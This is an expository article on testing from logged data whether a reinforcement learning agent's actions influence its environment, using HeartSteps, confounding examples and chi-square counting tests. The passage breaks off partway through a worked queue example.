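# Testing from logged data whether an agent's actions affect its environment

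## What it means for actions to affect an environment

In reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning by trial and error, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action. Its environment is whatever its actions might change. The agent's actions affect some environments, while others would have changed in the same way without it. An analyst who has only a record of past behaviour can use statistical tests to tell the two kinds apart.

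HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages people to walk, decides five times a day whether to send a suggestion that fits the user's surroundings. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes the version built for a 90-day trial with people in the stage 1 hypertension range. A suggestion may get someone walking within the half hour, but it is harder to tell whether it also changes the user. *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Bandit Structure in Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Gottesman and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes two possibilities for such an app: messages may annoy people until they stop using it, or people's responsiveness may depend only on things like the weather and their work schedule, so that past messages have no effect.

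Several trials bear on whether an agent's actions have lasting effects, but none settles the question. In the first HeartSteps trial, software randomised whether each of 37 participants received a suggestion five times a day for 42 days, and the suggestions raised step counts over the following 30 minutes (*Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data*, 2024). *The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) analysed 6,061 decision points and found that this effect shrank over the weeks. Each prompt could have tired the user slightly, but the decline could equally have come from the app's novelty fading, whatever it sent. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (Qian, 2025) found that early suggestions had a larger effect than late ones on habit formation measured at the end of the same trial, which points towards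 lasting influence.

*A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* (De La Torre, El Mistiri and colleagues, 2025) models ten participants from a later year-long trial one by one. For all ten, each extra message was associated with 13 to 26 more views of the app's pages that day. But the paper includes only participants with less than 40% of their data missing, which would tend to exclude anyone the messages had driven away.

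### States, actions and logs

The state describes the situation at one moment. In HeartSteps, it includes the user's location, the temperature, the steps taken in the past 30 minutes and yesterday's total. The action is either to send a suggestion or not to send one. The reward is the quantity the designers want to increase, here the logarithm of the step count over the next 30 minutes. The transition probabilities P(s'|s,a) give the chance of each next state s' when the agent takes action a in state s.

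A log is a recorded sequence of states, actions and next states that the analyst cannot extend. The logging policy is the rule by which the agent chose the recorded actions. It may be random, change over time and depend on the whole past. *Central Limit Theorems for Transition Probabilities of Controlled Markov Chains* (Su, Banerjee and Klabjan, 2025) allows for all of this, because in a controlled Markov chain the next state depends only on the current state and action, however the agent chose that action.

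An environment is controlled if P(s'|s,a) differs between actions in at least one state. It is autonomous if, for every state and action,

P(s'|s,a) = P(s'|s).

In a controlled environment, P(s'|s) depends on the logging policy because it is an average over the actions that policy took in s, whereas in an autonomous environment it is a fixed property of the environment.

### Two hypotheses with one name

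Researchers often call an autonomous environment a "contextual bandit", after the slot machines in probability textbooks, where the choice of lever affects the payout but not what the player faces next. Zhang and colleagues use the term this way and take the equation above as their null hypothesis. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) also distinguishes problems in which actions influence the next state from those in which they do not.

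Other authors mean something stronger. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines a contextual bandit as an environment whose next state is independent of the action and of the previous state:

P(s'|s,a) = P(s').

Su and colleagues also describe the contextual bandit as a model whose transitions don't depend on the previous state. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) use the term in a third way, for a decision process that stops after one step. This definition suits a trial in which each decision concerns a new person. They add that an app making many decisions about one person is unlikely to be a contextual bandit.

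The two equations differ whenever the next state depends on the current state but not on the action. Suppose the state is the weather, and rain follows a rainy day with probability 0.7 and a dry day with probability 0.2. Walking prompts don't change these probabilities, so the environment is autonomous, but tomorrow's weather still depends on today's. Given enough days, a test of the stronger equation would reject it, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the prompts had affected the weather. *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning for Malaria Control* (2021) includes a simulated decision problem of this kind. Zhang and colleagues state the weaker null, but one of the bandit environments in their simulations draws every next state uniformly at random, so it satisfies the stronger equation too.

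From here on, "contextual bandit" carries the weaker meaning: actions affect the immediate reward but not future states.

### Why a single step can be enough

The autonomous null concerns only the next state, but the designers of a health app care about next month. If the log records the full state and the null holds in every state, it follows by induction that actions don't affect the state next month either.

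Write Q(s'|s) for the transition probability that all actions share, and μₜ(s) for the chance that the environment is in state s at step t. The starting distribution μ₀ comes before any action, so no action can change it. Now suppose μₜ is the same however the agent has acted up to step t. One step later,

μₜ₊₁(s') = Σₛ μₜ(s) Q(s'|s).

No action appears on the right, so μₜ₊₁ is also the same for every sequence of actions. By induction, the same holds at every later time. An agent that adapts to everything it has seen can't change μ either, because all the actions it might choose lead to the same Q and their probabilities add up to one.

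An environment is controlled even if actions affect it only in some situations. If prompts make a large difference on Sunday evenings but none on weekday mornings, an analyst who looks only at weekday mornings will miss the effect.

The requirement of a full state is harder to meet. Suppose a prompt raises the user's irritation, which nobody records, and irritation lowers engagement a step later. If a coin flip decides each prompt, the next recorded engagement level is independent of the current prompt, so a one-step test misses the effect, which appears in engagement two steps after the prompt.

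Liao and colleagues dealt with this by adding a "dosage" variable to the state. At each decision time, the software multiplies the old dosage by 0.95 and adds 1 if the user has received any suggestion since the previous decision time. In data from the first trial, a higher recent dosage appeared to go with a weaker immediate effect and lower later rewards.

Including dosage in the state complicates a test of influence, because the software computes dosage from the actions, so the state responds to them by construction. The same problem arises with a more general approach that Gazi and colleagues mention, defining the state as the entire history. That state is always complete, but it contains the actions, so every environment counts as controlled. A useful test therefore checks whether the actions affect anything in the state besides dosage and the record of the actions themselves.

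### Four meanings of "controllable"

Actions have one-step influence if, contrary to the autonomous null, two of them give different probabilities for the next state in at least one state. Zhang and colleagues measure the size of this influence as the largest gap between P(s'|s,a) and P(s'|s,a') over all states and pairs of actions, which they call the maximum action variation.

An action can also affect the environment after a delay. For example, a prompt gets someone to walk today, that walk makes a walk tomorrow more likely, and weeks later the person has a habit. In Qian's two-step version, a first prompt adds β₁ directly to the final outcome. It also raises the probability of an intermediate event by ρ₁, and that event adds γ₂ to the outcome, so the total effect is β₁ + γ₂ρ₁. The two terms can cancel if they have opposite signs, so a total effect of zero on a final outcome does not show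 that the environment is autonomous. By the induction argument, if the state is fully recorded, any delayed effect must begin as a one-step effect on something in that state. If the record is partial, the delayed effect may be the only one that can be observed.

Control engineers usually define this effect in terms of reachability. Rudolf Kalman, who shaped the modern theory around 1960, asked whether a controller can steer a system from any state to any target. For a linear system xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ with n state variables and control u, it can exactly when the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n. The block B gives the control's effect on the state after one step, AB gives what remains of that effect after two steps, and so on. If B is zero, every later block is also zero, which is the linear form of the earlier induction argument.

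Influence does not imply reachability. Suppose a user either has an app or has deleted it for good. The chance of deletion at each step is 1% without a prompt and 3% with one. After 30 steps, 74% of users who were never prompted still have the app, compared with 40% of users who were prompted every time. The prompts have influence, but the agent cannot reach every state from every other because no action brings back a user who has deleted the app.

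A designer may care only about effects that matter for reward. A prompt that changes the app's count of unread messages affects the state, but the designer can ignore this effect if nothing else depends on the count. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines an exogenous variable as a part of the state that no action affects, directly or through other variables. If the reward is the sum of a term that depends only on exogenous variables and a second term for everything else, the best policy for the second term is also best for the whole problem. Actions can also affect the reward indirectly. In another of Qian's examples, a first prompt makes the user less likely to be eligible for a second. Say each prompt adds 10 units to the outcome, eligible users receive the second prompt half the time, and the first prompt cuts the chance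 of eligibility by 0.4. The net effect of the first prompt is then 10 − 10 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 8 units.

The tests in the following sections check for one-step and delayed influence. They do not measure reachability, and a positive result does not show whether the influence matters for reward.

### What a test can and cannot tell

The null hypothesis is the claim that the analyst tries to reject, in this case that the environment is autonomous. The analyst computes a statistic from the log, such as the difference in next-state frequencies between two actions. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least that extreme if the null is true. The analyst rejects the null when the p-value falls below a threshold fixed in advance, often 0.05. The test's false-alarm rate is how often it rejects a true null, and its power is how often it rejects a false one.

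Suppose a log shows the same state 200 times, 100 with a prompt and 100 without. The user is engaged at the next step 60 times after a prompt and 50 times without one. The usual comparison of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.16, so the test does not reject the null hypothesis. But if the true probabilities are 60% and 50%, a test on a log of this size has a power of only about 30%. With 400 occasions of each kind, the power would be about 80%. In the smaller log, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −4 to +24 percentage points, which includes zero but also effects large enough to matter to a designer. Failing to reject the null hypothesis therefore does not prove autonomy. The effect may be weak, or it may lie in states where the log has poor coverage, meaning few different actions. An unrecorded common cause of actions and next states, called a confounder,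 can also hide a real effect or create the appearance of one.

*Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, 2025) illustrates power and false alarms with a related test, which checks whether older observations still carry information once the recent ones are known. In simulations published in 2020, a tiger sits behind one of two doors and the agent listens for it, mishearing 15% of the time. When the log left out the tiger's position, the test rejected almost every time with 100 or more runs, provided that the recent past was defined as seven steps or fewer. When the log included the position, the rejection rate stayed mostly near the intended 5%. Shi notes that the same test sometimes raised too many false alarms in simulations from 2023.

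### The cost of a wrong answer

A bandit method picks the action with the best immediate reward, while a full planning method also estimates where each action leads. Zhang and colleagues compared the two in 2022 on a simulated river with six states, where reaching the large reward at the far end takes a run of correct moves. A bandit method may never learn the best policy in such an environment, even with unlimited data, because the first moves towards the far end bring no immediate reward. When the researchers replaced the river's transitions with random ones that ignored the action, the planning method did worse because it used its data to estimate effects that did not exist. They proposed an algorithm that weighs the evidence for each model as it runs. Theorists have since worked on choosing between learning algorithms during deployment, but Gazi and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it was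 not yet clear how to apply those results in practice with human users.

Liao and colleagues expected a bandit in a health app to send too many prompts if prompts help now but tire people later. Only one of the five earlier mobile health studies they reviewed used a method that accounted for more than the immediate reward.

The opposite mistake is harmful when data are scarce. Zhang and colleagues' simulated walking app has 24 states and two actions, so a full table of transition probabilities has 24 × 2 × 23 = 1,104 free entries to estimate, but one HeartSteps user supplies at most 450 decisions in 90 days.

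More data will eventually correct the planner's mistake but not the bandit's, so a designer who is unsure and has plenty of data is better off planning. With little data, a bandit can be the better choice, even in a controlled environment. Gazi and colleagues list a deliberately short planning horizon among the common ways to accept some bias in exchange for less variance. A designer who knows that prompts have a small lasting effect might still be right to ignore it for a single user over 90 days.

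## What a log can and cannot settle

Some questions about an environment cannot be answered from a log of any length. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the same kind would determine its value. Influence is not identified if a controlled environment and an autonomous one would produce the same data. The low power in the earlier example of 200 occasions was a milder problem, because more data would have solved it.

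P(s'|s,do(a)) is the chance that state s is followed by s' when somebody sets the action to a from outside, whatever the agent would have chosen. A log supplies only P(s'|s,a), the frequency of s' after the agent chose a in s. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, gives the standard conditions under which the two are equal. Consistency means a chosen action has the same outcome as the same action imposed from outside. Exchangeability means nothing outside the record links the choice of action to the outcome. Positivity means the agent has some chance of taking every action in every recorded situation.

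### A common cause outside the record

Suppose an agent decides each morning whether to take an umbrella, and the log contains its choice and whether it rained. The agent has seen a weather forecast, which is bad on half of all days. Rain follows a bad forecast with probability 0.8 and a good one with probability 0.2. The agent takes the umbrella with probability 0.9 after a bad forecast and 0.1 after a good one. In 1,000 typical days, the counts are:

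| Forecast | Umbrella | Days | Days with rain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Yes | 450 | 360 | 80% |
| Bad | No | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Good | Yes | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Good | No | 450 | 90 | 20% |
| Either | Yes | 500 | 370 | 74% |
| Either | No | 500 | 130 | 26% |

Umbrellas don't cause rain, but rain is far more common on days when people carry them. The forecast is a confounder. An analyst who sees only umbrella use and rain rejects autonomy, the hypothesis that actions don't affect the environment, and a longer log makes the p-value even smaller. An analyst who also has the forecast can compare days with the same forecast, and finds that rain is equally common with and without umbrellas.

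Adjusting for an inaccurately logged forecast removes only part of the gap in how often it rains on days with and without an umbrella. If the log contains the wrong forecast on a random 10% of days, then among days logged as having a bad forecast, it rains on 79% of those with an umbrella and 50% of those without, because half of the days without an umbrella in this group actually had a good forecast.

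An unrecorded reason for acting biases estimates from the log only if it also affects what happens next. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) illustrates this with a player who shoots only when healthy and close to the goal. A shot from there scores only if the player is healthy and the goalkeeper is not, and each of them is healthy half the time. A coach who doesn't know the player's health sees half of these shots go in. If the coach ordered a shot every time the player was close, only a quarter would go in. In another version, the player's health affects the decision to shoot but not the shot itself, so half the shots go in whether the player chooses to shoot or the coach orders it.

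For the same reason, an agent in a controlled Markov chain can base its actions on its whole history without causing confounding, as long as the log contains the full state.

Confounding can also mislead an analyst about which parts of the state respond to actions. Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, construct a case in which a hidden cause C drives both the action, a = C + noise, and a distractor, d = C + noise, which the action does not affect. The action does affect another variable, s = βa + noise. If β = 1, C has variance 1, and the noise has variance 0.1 in a and d and variance 1 in s, then the action has a correlation of 0.91 with the distractor and only 0.72 with the variable it controls.

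This construction compares the action with the distractor at the same moment. If C takes a fresh value at every step, the distractor's next value is independent of the action, so a test on next states is safe. If C keeps its value from one step to the next, the test fails because the action and the distractor's next value have a partial correlation of 0.48 given the distractor's current value.

### An effect hidden by good control

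A missing common cause can also hide a real effect. Suppose the outcome is Y = D + A + noise, where D is a disturbance and A is the action, so that one more unit of action raises the outcome by one unit. The agent tries to cancel the disturbance by playing A = −D + e, where e is a small independent error. Substituting gives Y = e + noise. Let var(D) = 1 and var(e) = 0.01. If the log leaves out D, the slope of a regression of Y on A is

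cov(A,Y) / var(A) = 0.01 / 1.01 ≈ 0.01,

about a hundredth of the true effect. If the noise has variance 1, a test needs about 80,000 steps to detect this slope with 80% power, and the estimate will still be 0.01. If the log includes D, a regression on both A and D recovers the slope of 1, and about 800 steps are enough. All the information comes from e, the part of the action that does not cancel the disturbance. With a perfect regulator e is zero, and neither log reveals the effect.

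Many methods for inferring causes from correlations assume faithfulness, roughly that a causal effect always leaves some correlation behind. The usual defence is that effects would cancel exactly only by an unlikely coincidence. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, objects that such cancellation is no coincidence in a control system, because the system's function is to hold a quantity steady against disturbances.

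Kennaway simulated a controller that changes its output O at a rate proportional to the gap between a target and a measured quantity P, where P = O + D and D is a disturbance. The correlation between O and P was 0.002, although O directly affects P. The correlation between O and D was −0.999, although D affects O only through P. Small changes to the parameters or a longer run would not produce a correlation between O and P. But these correlations each involve only two variables. An analyst who also has D can subtract it from P to get exactly O, so here too recording the missing variable solves the problem.

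Long gaps between observations can also hide an effect. In another of Kennaway's examples, the current through a capacitor is proportional to how fast the voltage across it changes, so the voltage's path completely determines the current. But if the voltage varies randomly and the analyst samples it at long intervals, the recorded voltages and currents are nearly independent by any measure. The connection appears only in samples close enough together to trace the voltage's path.

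### Actions the agent never or rarely tried

Two rooms each have a thermostat that turns a heater on whenever the room is cold and off whenever it is warm. The heater works in one room but is broken in the other, so the second room is an autonomous environment.

| Room now | Heater | Chance of warm next, broken heater | Chance of warm next, working heater | In the log? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | On | 0.7 | 0.7 | Yes |
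| Cold | Off | 0.7 | 0.1 | Never |
| Warm | Off | 0.6 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Warm | On | 0.6 | 0.95 | Never |

A log's probability is the product of the probabilities of its first state, each action under the logging policy, and each next state. The rooms differ only in rows that the thermostat never uses, so every log is equally probable in both. Every test therefore rejects autonomy equally often in the two rooms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate when the heater is broken has 5% power when the heater works.

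The log does limit the size of the effect. A long log shows that a cold room with the heater on becomes warm with probability 0.7. With the heater off, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1, so the heater could change a cold room's chance of becoming warm by between −30 and +70 percentage points.

A few departures from the rule would help a lot. Suppose somebody switches the heater off on three cold occasions, and the analyst rejects autonomy if the room stays cold each time. The analyst would then reject autonomy with probability 0.3³ = 2.7% if the heater is broken and 0.9³ = 73% if it works. Yu constructs a more extreme case, a family of environments with two actions. A learner that only observes behaviour must fall short of the best result in at least one of them, even with unlimited data, but a single informative intervention lets it achieve the best result in all of them.

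Many agents explore less as they learn. If they reduce exploration quickly enough, even an infinite log contains only finitely many tries of some action. Su and colleagues prove that if the probabilities of taking an action in some state have a finite sum over all time steps, there is an environment whose transition probabilities no estimator can learn, however long the log.

The proof uses an action that the agent takes with probability 1/(i+1)² at step i. These probabilities add up to about 1.6, so the expected number of tries is below two. Suppose the agent tries the action at most N times. The action can lead to 2(N+1) next states, arranged in N+1 pairs, and each pair has a total probability of 1/(N+1). For each pair, an unknown bit determines how that probability is split between the two states. The chance that a given pair never occurs is at least (N/(N+1))ᴺ, which is more than 1/3.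 If the pair never occurs, the log contains no information about its bit, and a guess is wrong half the time. Any estimator can therefore miss by a fixed amount with probability greater than 1/6.

The number of tries is finite but has no fixed ceiling. The bound of 1/6 still holds if N is so large that the agent makes more than N tries less than 3% of the time. More importantly, the result only shows that such an environment exists. In other environments, a few tries may reveal a lot.

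The two rooms give a similar limit for tests. Suppose that when the room is cold, the thermostat departs from its rule with probability 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, and that it always follows the rule when the room is warm. Since (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)… = 1/2, an endless log has at least a 50% chance of containing no departure. Logs without departures are equally probable in both rooms, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate cannot have power above 55%.

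An agent can still reduce its exploration somewhat over time. Su and colleagues allow the expected wait before the i-th return to a state and action to grow in proportion to i^α, for some α below 1. A log of n steps then contains at least on the order of n^(1/(1+α)) tries, or about 10,000 for α = 1/2 and a million steps. If the influence of the distant past also fades quickly enough, the estimated transition probabilities follow a central limit theorem, on which the counting tests of the next section rely. The theory does not yet cover an action that the agent takes with probability 1/i at step i, which falls between the two results. The agent never stops trying this action, but a million steps contain only about 14 tries.

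### When one policy is enough

*Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius, 2021) gives conditions under which a finding of influence in a log does not depend on the policy that produced the log. The analysis divides the state into entities, such as a robot arm and an object on a table, and treats each state s separately. The first proposition covers policies whose action probabilities depend only on s. Under such a policy, the action has a direct effect on an entity's next state exactly when the action and that next state are statistically dependent given s.

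The second proposition extends this to other policies. A policy has full support if it gives every action a positive probability. If the entity's next state depends on the action under even one policy, it does so under every policy with full support.

The proof begins with a policy under which the next state depends on the action. That policy sometimes takes two actions, a₁ and a₂, that give different probabilities for the next state. The environment sets these probabilities, so they are the same under any other policy. A policy with full support also takes both actions, so the next state depends on the action under that policy too. If the next state is independent of the action under a policy with full support, then all actions lead to the same probabilities, because that policy takes every action.

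Data from a policy that tries only some of the available actions can prove that an agent influences its environment, but cannot rule it out. Suppose a heater has the settings off, low and high, and the low setting is broken. If the policy chooses randomly between off and low, the log will show no effect, although the high setting would warm the room.

In this framework, influence depends on the situation, not on the action the agent takes. A robot arm that is next to an object and moves away still has influence over it at that moment, because another action would have pushed the object.

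Seitzer and colleagues assume that the analyst observes the full state and that the entities don't affect one another within a single step. Their propositions are about exact probabilities and don't specify how much data a test needs. Mutual information measures dependence and is zero only when the variables are independent. In the cold room with a working heater, the mutual information between the action and the next state is 0.30 bits if the policy chooses on and off equally often. A policy that switches the heater off 1% of the time also has full support, but the mutual information falls to 0.011 bits.

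### An agent's own log and someone else's

These propositions require a policy that acts only on the recorded state. Schulte and Poupart argue that an agent learning from its own experience meets this requirement automatically. It has access to everything that led to its choices, so no hidden cause can affect both its exploratory actions and what follows. The conditional probabilities it estimates are therefore causal.

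They say problems arise when the agent learns from a log of someone else's behaviour. Records of expert Go games are safe because both players can see the whole board. A record of human driving may be unsafe. If the driver reacted to the tail light of the car in front but the log contains only the cars' positions and speeds, the tail light is a confounder.

The argument is sound, but it depends on whether the log contains everything the agent acted on, not on whose experience it records. If a company's log keeps only a summary of what its own agent observed, the company's analysts are in the same position as the coach. An outsider with the agent's complete inputs is as well placed as the agent. Schulte and Poupart's formal condition, observation-equivalence, reflects this by requiring that the policy that produced the data and the policy the agent learns use the same observations.

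A complete record does not guarantee an answer either. The thermostat has full access to its own inputs, but its experience is the same whether or not the heater works. With the regulator A = −D + e, confounding hides the effect if the log leaves out D, and including D removes the confounding but leaves only the small error e to learn from. An analyst needs some variation in the action that the recorded state does not explain and that is linked to the outcome only through the action. An agent's own experience rules out other links, but the agent must still explore to supply the variation.

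### States that never repeat

With a few discrete states, an analyst can compare actions within each state. A continuous state, such as an exact temperature, never occurs twice, so the analyst must compare actions taken in similar states. The autonomous null then becomes the hypothesis that the next state and the action are conditionally independent, meaning that once the current state is known, the next state carries no information about the action.

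In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2019) prove that no test can check conditional independence without further assumptions. If a test keeps its false-alarm rate at or below 5% for every continuous distribution that satisfies the null, its power is at most 5% against every alternative, at any sample size. Such a test is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

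*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that shows why. In a version adapted to an agent, the action and the next state each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of the current state plus independent noise of variance 1. Their correlation is 0.89, and the current state seems irrelevant. But once that digit is known, the action gives no further information about the next state, so the environment is autonomous. As in the umbrella problem, the correlation comes from a common cause, but here the log contains that cause, in a digit that nobody would think to check.

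The proof uses this trick against any test. Suppose a test detects control in some environment more than 5% of the time. Shah and Peters cut off each state reading far down its binary expansion and write the digits of the action after the cut. The readings barely change, so the test still rejects more than 5% of the time. But the state now encodes the action, so once the state is known, the action adds no information about the next state. The null is therefore true in this altered environment, and the test's false-alarm rate is above 5%.

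The theorem concerns independent observations, but it also limits tests on logs, whose steps depend on one another. A log can consist of many independent one-step episodes, and a test that is valid for every log must be valid for those too. The theorem still applies when the action is a choice between on and off, because only the current state has to be continuous.

Rounding the state to a few values avoids the theorem but can bring back confounding. Suppose an analyst records every temperature between 10 and 20 degrees as "cool". If the agent's action and the next state both depend on whether the temperature is above or below 15, the exact temperature is a confounder, like the forecast in the umbrella example. With the same probabilities as in that example, the comparison within "cool" would again be 74% against 26%.

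For a test to have any power, the analyst has to rule out some autonomous environments in advance. *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) lists several assumptions that do this, including a known or well-estimated distribution of the action given the state, and a distribution that changes smoothly with the state. The action distribution is known when software drew the actions at random and recorded the probabilities, as a later section describes. Smoothness excludes environments in which the thirtieth digit of the state matters.

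Shah and Peters instead propose predicting both the action and the outcome from the state, then testing whether the two sets of errors are correlated. For the false-alarm rate to approach its intended level as the log grows, the main requirement is that the product of the two mean squared errors in estimating the true average action and outcome given the state shrinks faster than 1/n. Because only the product matters, neither prediction has to be especially good. With 10,000 observations, for example, two estimates that are each off by well under 0.01 in mean squared error would be accurate enough.

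This test has power only if the action and the outcome are correlated on average over all states. If an action raises the outcome in half of the states and lowers it equally in the other half, the test can miss the effect completely. More flexible tests can detect such effects, but according to the survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), they typically need larger samples and more computation.

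In practice, false alarms are more likely to come from poor predictions than from hidden digits. He and colleagues studied a flexible test that also relies on predictions from the state. In one of their simulations, it rejected a true null 21% of the time when the same features of the state drove both the predictions and the dependence under test, and 10% of the time when different features did. More test observations can make this worse if the prediction errors stay the same, because the threshold for rejection falls towards zero but the bias does not. The test then ends up rejecting almost every time. An analyst with a longer log therefore has to use some of the extra data to improve the predictions.

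## Counting tests for small state spaces

When the state takes only a few values, each one appears many times in a log. An analyst can count what followed each action in each state and test whether the counts differ between actions by more than chance would explain. This requires neither a predictive model nor a smoothness assumption.

### From counts to probabilities

Let N(s,a) be the number of times the log shows action a in state s. Each of these occasions is a visit to the pair (s,a). Let N(s,a,s') be the number of those visits that led to s'. The estimated transition probability is

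P̂(s'|s,a) = N(s,a,s') / N(s,a).

If 60 of 200 visits lead to s', the estimated probability of moving to s' is 0.30. Its standard error would be √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200) = 0.032 if the visits were independent. But the steps of a log depend on one another, because each step starts in the state where the previous one ended, and the agent may choose its actions based on earlier outcomes.

The central limit theorem of Su and colleagues, in their 2025 paper (since revised), shows that the coin-flip formula is still right for a long log. It concerns the scaled errors

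√N(s,a) · [P̂(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,a)],

which jointly approach a normal distribution with mean zero as the log grows. Each one has variance P(s'|s,a)(1 − P(s'|s,a)). Within a pair, the errors for two next states s' and s'' have covariance −P(s'|s,a)P(s''|s,a), which is negative because a visit that leads to s' can't also lead to s''. These are the variances and covariances of repeated rolls of a die. Between different pairs, the errors are independent in the limit.

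The theorem needs two assumptions. The first, described in the previous section, is that the agent keeps returning to each state and action, and that the waits between returns don't grow too fast.

The other assumption, called mixing, is that the past has less and less effect on later entries in the log. Two histories that are identical before step i but differ in the state and action at step i may give different probabilities for an event from step j onwards. The largest such difference for each j, added up over all later steps j, must stay below a fixed limit. For example, in a two-state chain where a short queue becomes long with probability 0.3 and a long one becomes short with probability 0.5, the effect of the starting state is multiplied by 1 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.2 at each step, so after five steps it is about 0.0003. *A Point on Discrete versus Continuous State-Space Markov Chains* (Muia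 and Longla, 2024) proves that this effect shrinks exponentially for a family of two-state chains.

The proof uses a different way to generate the log. Every pair (s,a) has a long list of next states, and each entry is an independent draw from P(·|s,a). Whenever the agent takes action a in state s, it moves to the next unused entry on that pair's list. A log made this way has the same distribution as a real one, however the agent chooses its actions. The estimate P̂(s'|s,a) is the share of s' among the first N(s,a) entries of the list for (s,a). Different pairs use different lists, which is why the errors in their estimates become independent.

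N(s,a) is random and may depend on the entries, but the two assumptions ensure that N(s,a) divided by its expected value approaches one. In a long log, the agent therefore reads nearly the same number of entries as if the number had been fixed in advance, and the ordinary central limit theorem for independent draws applies.

### Agents that learn from their history

A theorem limited to policies with fixed probabilities would exclude most learning agents. Older proofs often cut a chain into pieces at each return to a chosen state and treat the pieces as independent copies, which fails if the agent changes its policy between pieces.

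Learning can bias the estimates in a short log. Suppose an action succeeds half the time, and an agent tries it once and then tries it again only if the first try succeeded. The estimated success rate is 0 with probability 1/2, 0.5 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, so it averages 0.375 rather than 0.5. The bias arises because the agent stops collecting data after an initial failure, so the low estimate is never corrected. If the agent keeps returning to the action, later tries far outnumber the early ones and the bias disappears.

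The mixing assumption still excludes some learners. An agent might try each action for a week and then favour whichever did better. These early outcomes would influence its behaviour in every later week, but mixing requires such influence to fade over time.

### Testing a known table of probabilities

Su and colleagues derive a goodness-of-fit test from their theorem. It applies when the analyst already has a complete table of transition probabilities and wants to know whether the log fits it. For each pair (s,a), the analyst computes

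Σ [N(s,a,s') − N(s,a)P(s'|s,a)]² / [N(s,a)P(s'|s,a)],

where the sum runs over the next states s' that have positive probability. Each term is the squared gap between an observed and an expected count, divided by the expected count. If the table is right, the sum approximately follows a chi-square distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared independent standard normal variables. Its number of degrees of freedom, which is also its average value, is one less than the number of possible next states. One drops out because the counts have to add up to N(s,a). Since the pairs are independent in the limit, the analyst can add their statistics and their degrees of freedom.

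*Inference on Markov Chain* (Chen, 2026) applies the version of the test without actions to a video game in which players try to upgrade a weapon to level 10. From levels 1 to 8, the published odds are 50% for dropping a level, 40% for rising one and 10% for jumping straight to level 10. The full table of odds has 11 rows and 28 non-zero entries, so the test has 28 − 11 = 17 degrees of freedom, and players reject the published odds at the 5% level if the statistic exceeds 27.6.

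Players can pool many short runs by adding up their counts, because the likelihood of the combined data depends only on the totals. Chen warns that people may upload only their unlucky runs. Pooling also assumes that every run follows the same probabilities, which is reasonable for a game but less so for the users of a health app. If the app sends more prompts to more active users, the user's identity is a confounder, like the forecast in the umbrella example.

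### Testing whether the actions differ

The autonomous null doesn't supply a table. It requires only that all actions in a state share the same next-state probabilities, Q(s'|s), whatever these are. The analyst has to estimate Q from the log by pooling the actions:

Q̂(s'|s) = Σₐ N(s,a,s') / Σₐ N(s,a).

The test statistic for state s puts this estimate where the known probabilities stood before:

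X²(s) = Σₐ Σₛ' [N(s,a,s') − N(s,a)Q̂(s'|s)]² / [N(s,a)Q̂(s'|s)].

Estimating Q from the same data makes the fit look better than it should, and the test corrects for this with fewer degrees of freedom. To see how many, fix the state and write Nₐ for N(s,a), N for the total number of visits to the state, and P̂ₐ for the estimate under action a. For each next state,

Σₐ Nₐ(P̂ₐ − Q)² = Σₐ Nₐ(P̂ₐ − Q̂)² + N(Q̂ − Q)².

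This is the usual way of splitting variation into a part around the average and a part due to the average. Divide every term by Q and add up over the next states. With k actions and d next states that can follow s, the left side becomes the goodness-of-fit statistic for a known Q, which has k(d − 1) degrees of freedom. The last term compares the pooled estimate with the truth and has d − 1. The middle term is X²(s), except that it has Q in the denominator where X²(s) has Q̂, and in a long log this makes no difference. The central limit theorem makes the two terms on the right independent, so their degrees of freedom must add up to those on the left. X²(s) therefore has

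k(d − 1) − (d − 1) = (k − 1)(d − 1)

degrees of freedom.

Here k counts only the actions the agent took in that state. For the thermostat in the previous section, k = 1 in both states, so the statistic and its degrees of freedom are both zero and the test cannot be applied.

The test is much older than the theorem that extends it to learning agents. Anderson and Goodman (1957), in *Statistical Inference about Markov Chains*, derived tests of this form to check whether a chain's transition probabilities stay constant over time. Their tests compare one table of counts per period, whereas the test on an agent's log compares one table per action. Yarnold (2018), in *Using ODA to Confirm a First Order Markov Steady State Process*, describes the version for periods using a survey in which British respondents called themselves middle class or working class. Each of the two starting classes gives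 a statistic with one degree of freedom, and the sum of the two statistics has two degrees of freedom.

Anderson and Goodman worked mainly with many repetitions of a chain. Billingsley (1961), in *Statistical Methods in Markov Chains*, gave the theory for one long unbroken chain, which is closer to a log. Su and colleagues' proof extends his technique of prepared lists to chains with actions.

### A worked example

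Suppose the software at a support desk records every minute whether the queue is short or long, and applies one of two scheduling rules, action 0 or action 1. The log contains these counts:

| Queue now | Action | Visits | Queue changes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 200 | 60 | 30% |
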